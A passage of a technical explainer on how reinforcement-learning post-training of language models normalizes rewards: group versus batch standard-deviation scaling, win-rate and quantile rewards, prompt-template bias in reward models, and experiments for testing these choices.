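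Dividing by a group's standard deviation carries a further risk when scores can take many values, because the standard deviation can be tiny. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train models to recommend films, books and music that people suggested on Reddit. They prove that with eight responses and rewards of 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant. If the reward is instead the fraction of people who suggested a title, a group in which only one response names a suggested title gets the same advantages whether 1 of 40 people suggested it or all 40 did. One run with fractional rewards diverged after about 850 steps, but another that also controlled the length of the lists was stable.

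### Scaling by the whole batch

A batch contains groups of responses to many prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch controls the size of updates without giving each prompt its own divisor. *SeeUPO* (2026) shows that scaling by the same constants throughout a batch leaves the best policy update unchanged, while a divisor that varies by prompt can break the method's convergence guarantee. The constants still vary between batches and are noisy when batches are small, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

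The choice of mean matters more for offsets. Some methods subtract the batch's mean instead of the group's, which leaves each prompt's offset in place. The table shows the results of four methods on the running example, with the two prompts treated as a batch, before and after adding 2 to both scores on prompt B.

| Method | Advantages on A | Advantages on B | On A after the offset | On B after the offset |
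|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean, no division | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.25, −0.25 | No change | No change |
| Group mean, group standard deviation | +1.00, −1.00 | +1.00, −1.00 | No change | No change |
| Group mean, batch standard deviation of the centered scores | +1.37, −1.37 | +0.34, −0.34 | No change | No change |
| Batch mean, batch standard deviation | +1.52, −1.18 | +0.17, −0.51 | +0.11, −1.65 | +0.99, +0.55 |

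In the last row, the offset makes training raise the probability of both responses to B. This adds noise but little lasting bias, because the better response still gets the larger update. The offset has a subtler effect if a developer subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the batch's raw scores. The offset on B then raises the divisor from 0.74 to 1.14, which makes every update in the batch 35 percent smaller.

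Experiments have found only small differences between these methods. *Magistral* (2025), a paper on Mistral's reasoning model, compared scaling by group, scaling by minibatch (part of a batch) and no scaling. It found no significant difference in performance or in how fast responses grew longer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) made a similar comparison by training an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run. All three methods performed about equally well, with batch scaling marginally ahead. Repeated runs of the paper's final recipe had an error margin of 0.02 in the estimated final pass rate, so the comparison could have missed a small advantage for any method.

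In *Part I* (2025), researchers trained models with four and eight billion parameters on either 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard mathematics problems. On the easy set, the rewards soon became almost identical, and removing the division by the batch's standard deviation made training more stable. On the hard set, removing it made little difference. Batch scaling can therefore also destabilize training when most of a batch is easy. When the researchers subtracted the group's mean, dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's.

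More recent results are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the division improved its measure of how faithfully a model expresses uncertainty by 0.06 on average. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* uses a test based on survey questions about public opinion, where lower scores are better. With groups of two, the score was 0.508 with the division and 0.491 without it. With groups of four, it was 0.207 with the division and 0.181 without it. The paper reports that only the second difference is meaningful, and that it is slight. Li and colleagues compared group and batch scaling in ten combinations of model and dataset. In six of them, models trained with group scaling found more of the titles people had suggested. The differences ranged from 1.21 percentage points in favor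 of group scaling to 0.35 against it.

These results provide little evidence about scale factors that come from a reward model or a rubric, because most of the experiments used automatic checks or other rewards of 0 or 1, which already have the same scale on every prompt. With those rewards, there is no artificial scale factor to remove, so the division can only change how much each prompt counts. Dividing could help when a reward model compresses its scores on some prompts, but these experiments don't show whether it does.

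Normalizing the advantages also doesn't remove scale factors from other parts of training. In *PrismaCoder*, Sun, Gong and colleagues (2026) train models to write code for charts and web pages, with a separate rubric for each task. They describe their normalized rubric scores as having a consistent scale across tasks, then apply GRPO's formula, which would remove a prompt's offset and scale factor anyway. But before training, they choose 5,000 of 20,000 tasks in each domain based on the variance in scores across five responses. A rubric that doubles the gaps between scores quadruples this variance, making its task more likely to be selected even if the responses are no more varied. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* also uses one rubric per prompt but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a rubric that doubles the gaps would double the size of that prompt's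 updates.

### Win rates and quantiles

A developer can also discard the original scale before calculating the advantages. In Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a judge compares every pair of responses in a group, and the reward of response *i* is its win rate:

*Rᵢ* = (number of other responses that *i* beats) / (*G* − 1)

If every comparison has one winner, the average reward in a group is always 0.5. A group of four excellent stories and a group of four terrible ones both get rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 if the judge's verdicts are consistent. Any offset that depends only on the prompt therefore cancels out.

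Motwani and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to write fiction using win rates, with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. The trained model won 73.9 percent of comparisons with the original on FictionBench, a creative-writing benchmark, while a model trained on absolute rubric scores won 57.5 percent. However, the win-rate method also introduced the criteria gradually, starting with one and adding another every 100 steps, so the two figures don't show how much of the gain came from using win rates.

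Quantile rewards apply the same idea to separate scores. A response's reward is the fraction of reference responses to the same prompt that score lower than it does. If the references are the other responses in the group, this fraction equals the response's win rate when the higher score always wins. Any change in context that preserves the order of a prompt's scores leaves the quantiles unchanged, even if the change in scores can't be described by a single offset and scale factor.

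Ranking responses within a group discards the size of the gaps between their scores. Scores of 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48 become 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so a difference of 0.01, which may be noise, counts as much as a difference of 0.40. The average win rate within a group also stays at 0.5, whereas ranking responses against a fixed set of references lets rewards rise as the policy improves. But a quantile of 0.8 means the same on two prompts only if their references are equally good.

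### Removing prompt-template bias

In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues describe how a score offset between prompts can lead to errors in comparing responses to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model learns to give high scores to technical articles written for prompts that ask for them. This does no harm as long as all the responses to those prompts are technical articles. But if the offset depends partly on the format of the response, a technical article written for a prompt that asks for an advertisement may also get a higher score. Training then teaches the policy to write technical articles regardless of what the user wants.

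Their remedy adds a second output to the reward model. This output, *C*, reads the prompt up to its last token and estimates the average reward of the responses to it. The training loss includes a small multiple of

[*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *C*]² + [*r*(*x*, *y*₂) − *C*]²

During PPO, *C* is subtracted from the reward. In one example, the prompt asked for an advertising phrase, but an ordinary reward model scored a technical article (−3.01) above an advertisement (−3.15). With the added output, the rewards were −5.76 for the article and −4.19 for the advertisement, so the advertisement ranked first.

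Subtracting *C* cannot have caused that reversal, because the model calculates *C* before reading the response, so it is the same for both responses. The reward model must have changed during training. When *C* is halfway between the two rewards, the added loss equals half the square of the gap between them, so it has the side effect of pulling the scores of good and bad responses together.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with several versions of the reward model. The first four benchmarks in the table test knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, and MT-Bench rates conversations on a ten-point scale.

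| Correction in the reward model | MMLU | DROP | BBH | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.82 | 29.53 | 31.65 | 36.57 | 3.09 |
| Prompt | 43.84 | 31.61 | 30.99 | 38.50 | 2.98 |
| Length (an earlier method) | 42.29 | 29.82 | 32.01 | 39.43 | 3.12 |
| Prompt and length | 45.94 | 31.57 | 32.04 | 38.75 | 3.67 |

The prompt correction alone improved scores on two benchmarks, barely changed the score on one and slightly lowered scores on the other two. Combined with a correction for length, it gave the best score on three of the five. It also made the reward model worse at choosing between ordinary chat responses, where accuracy fell from 89.7 to 74.0 percent. Some of the benefit may come from giving PPO an easier baseline to learn. Training the policy on the new reward without subtracting *C* would separate that effect from the change in the reward model. None of the benchmarks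 directly measures whether the trained policy follows the format the user asked for.

### Uneven contexts within a group

All methods that subtract a group's mean reward assume that its responses were scored in the same context. Suppose four equally good responses to one prompt each deserve 0.6, but the judge scores two of them with lenient examples that add 0.2. The scores are 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so GRPO's advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the first two responses more likely and the others less likely, although the scores differ only because of the examples. If all four had received the extra 0.2, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would have no effect on the update.

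In general, if response *i* has quality *qᵢ* and its context adds *cᵢ*, the centered score is

(*qᵢ* − average quality) + (*cᵢ* − average offset)

Subtracting the mean removes only the part of the offset that the whole group shares, and dividing by the standard deviation can amplify the rest. If the lenient examples added only 0.02 to two of four otherwise equal scores, the advantages would still be +1, +1, −1 and −1. Without the division, an offset of 0.02 would give advantages of ±0.01 and an offset of 0.2 would give ±0.1, so the harm would be in proportion to the error.

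The long-term effect depends on how each response gets its context. If software assigns examples at random, good and bad responses are equally likely to get examples that raise their scores, and the effect on the centered scores averages out over many groups. The model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. Dividing by the standard deviation slows learning further, because the random offsets increase the standard deviation. If quality and context each contribute a standard deviation of 0.1, the total is about 0.14, and the advantages due to quality shrink by about 29 percent.

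Differences in context do much more harm when the context depends on the response. A system might retrieve examples that resemble each response, or write a new rubric for it. If short answers tend to get lenient rubrics, training will make answers shorter, and more samples will only make this effect more consistent. The simplest remedy is to choose one context, or one set of contexts to average over, before scoring and use it for the whole group of responses.

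A shared context can still add noise if it changes each time the prompt comes up and affects which response ranks higher. In the recommendation data that Li and colleagues used, an average of 5.3 people had answered each request for films. The original training method picked one person's answer and rewarded all eight generated lists for matching it, but another person's answer could have favored a different list. The choice of person accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the advantages. In 55 percent of the groups of eight, every list got the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from them.

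Li and colleagues instead rewarded a title if anyone suggested it, which reduced these empty comparisons to 12 percent. They also trained on each request equally often, instead of once per person who answered. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the new method needed 25 to 53 percent as many steps to match the performance the original reached after 2,000 steps. With much longer training, the two methods often performed similarly, as expected if the main problem was noise.

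### When a prompt's average is worth keeping

In ordinary policy training, the developer chooses the prompts and the policy chooses only the responses. The average reward on a prompt therefore doesn't indicate which response is better, so subtracting it removes noise even if the average measures quality perfectly. This is consistent with the finding that centering scores led Poolwise's filter to keep worse responses, because a filter also chooses among prompts.

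Subtracting a group's average reward can discard useful information when the policy affects that average. Suppose a developer gives two responses a bonus for being different from each other. Both get the same bonus, so it cancels, and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* shows that GRPO with groups of two can't respond to it. Similarly, if a model's careless first answer confuses the user, all its possible second answers may score poorly, and comparing only those second answers would never penalize the first.

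The average is also worth keeping when a developer uses scores to decide which prompts or responses to train on. There it helps if it reflects quality and does harm if it reflects the leniency of the context. A training experiment could distinguish these cases by filtering the same pool in three ways:

- by raw scores
- by scores with each prompt's average subtracted
- by scores in which each prompt's average is replaced with that of another prompt, chosen at random

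The developer would train the same starting model on each selection, with the same number of responses in each, and have people rate each trained model's answers to new prompts. If raw scores produce the best model, the averages contain useful information. If centered scores do best and raw scores do no better than shuffled ones, the averages are mostly noise. The developer would also need to train a fourth model on the responses that people rated highest. If that model is no better than one trained on a random selection, the training is too weak to show whether the filter matters.

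For reinforcement learning, the developer could add known offsets to the scores on a random half of the prompts, then compare subtracting the group's mean with subtracting the batch's mean. In theory, such offsets mainly affect speed, so the developer should record both how many steps each method takes to reach a given level and its final level. To test the division, the developer could train on a reward model's scores with and without it, then repeat both runs after multiplying the scores on half of the prompts by 3. If dividing helps only after the multiplication, the original scores probably had no large artificial scale factors.

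Detecting small effects requires repeated runs. If final accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, five runs of each method give a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.015 for the difference between the two methods' averages. Five runs would be enough to detect a difference of 0.03 reliably, but not one of 0.01.
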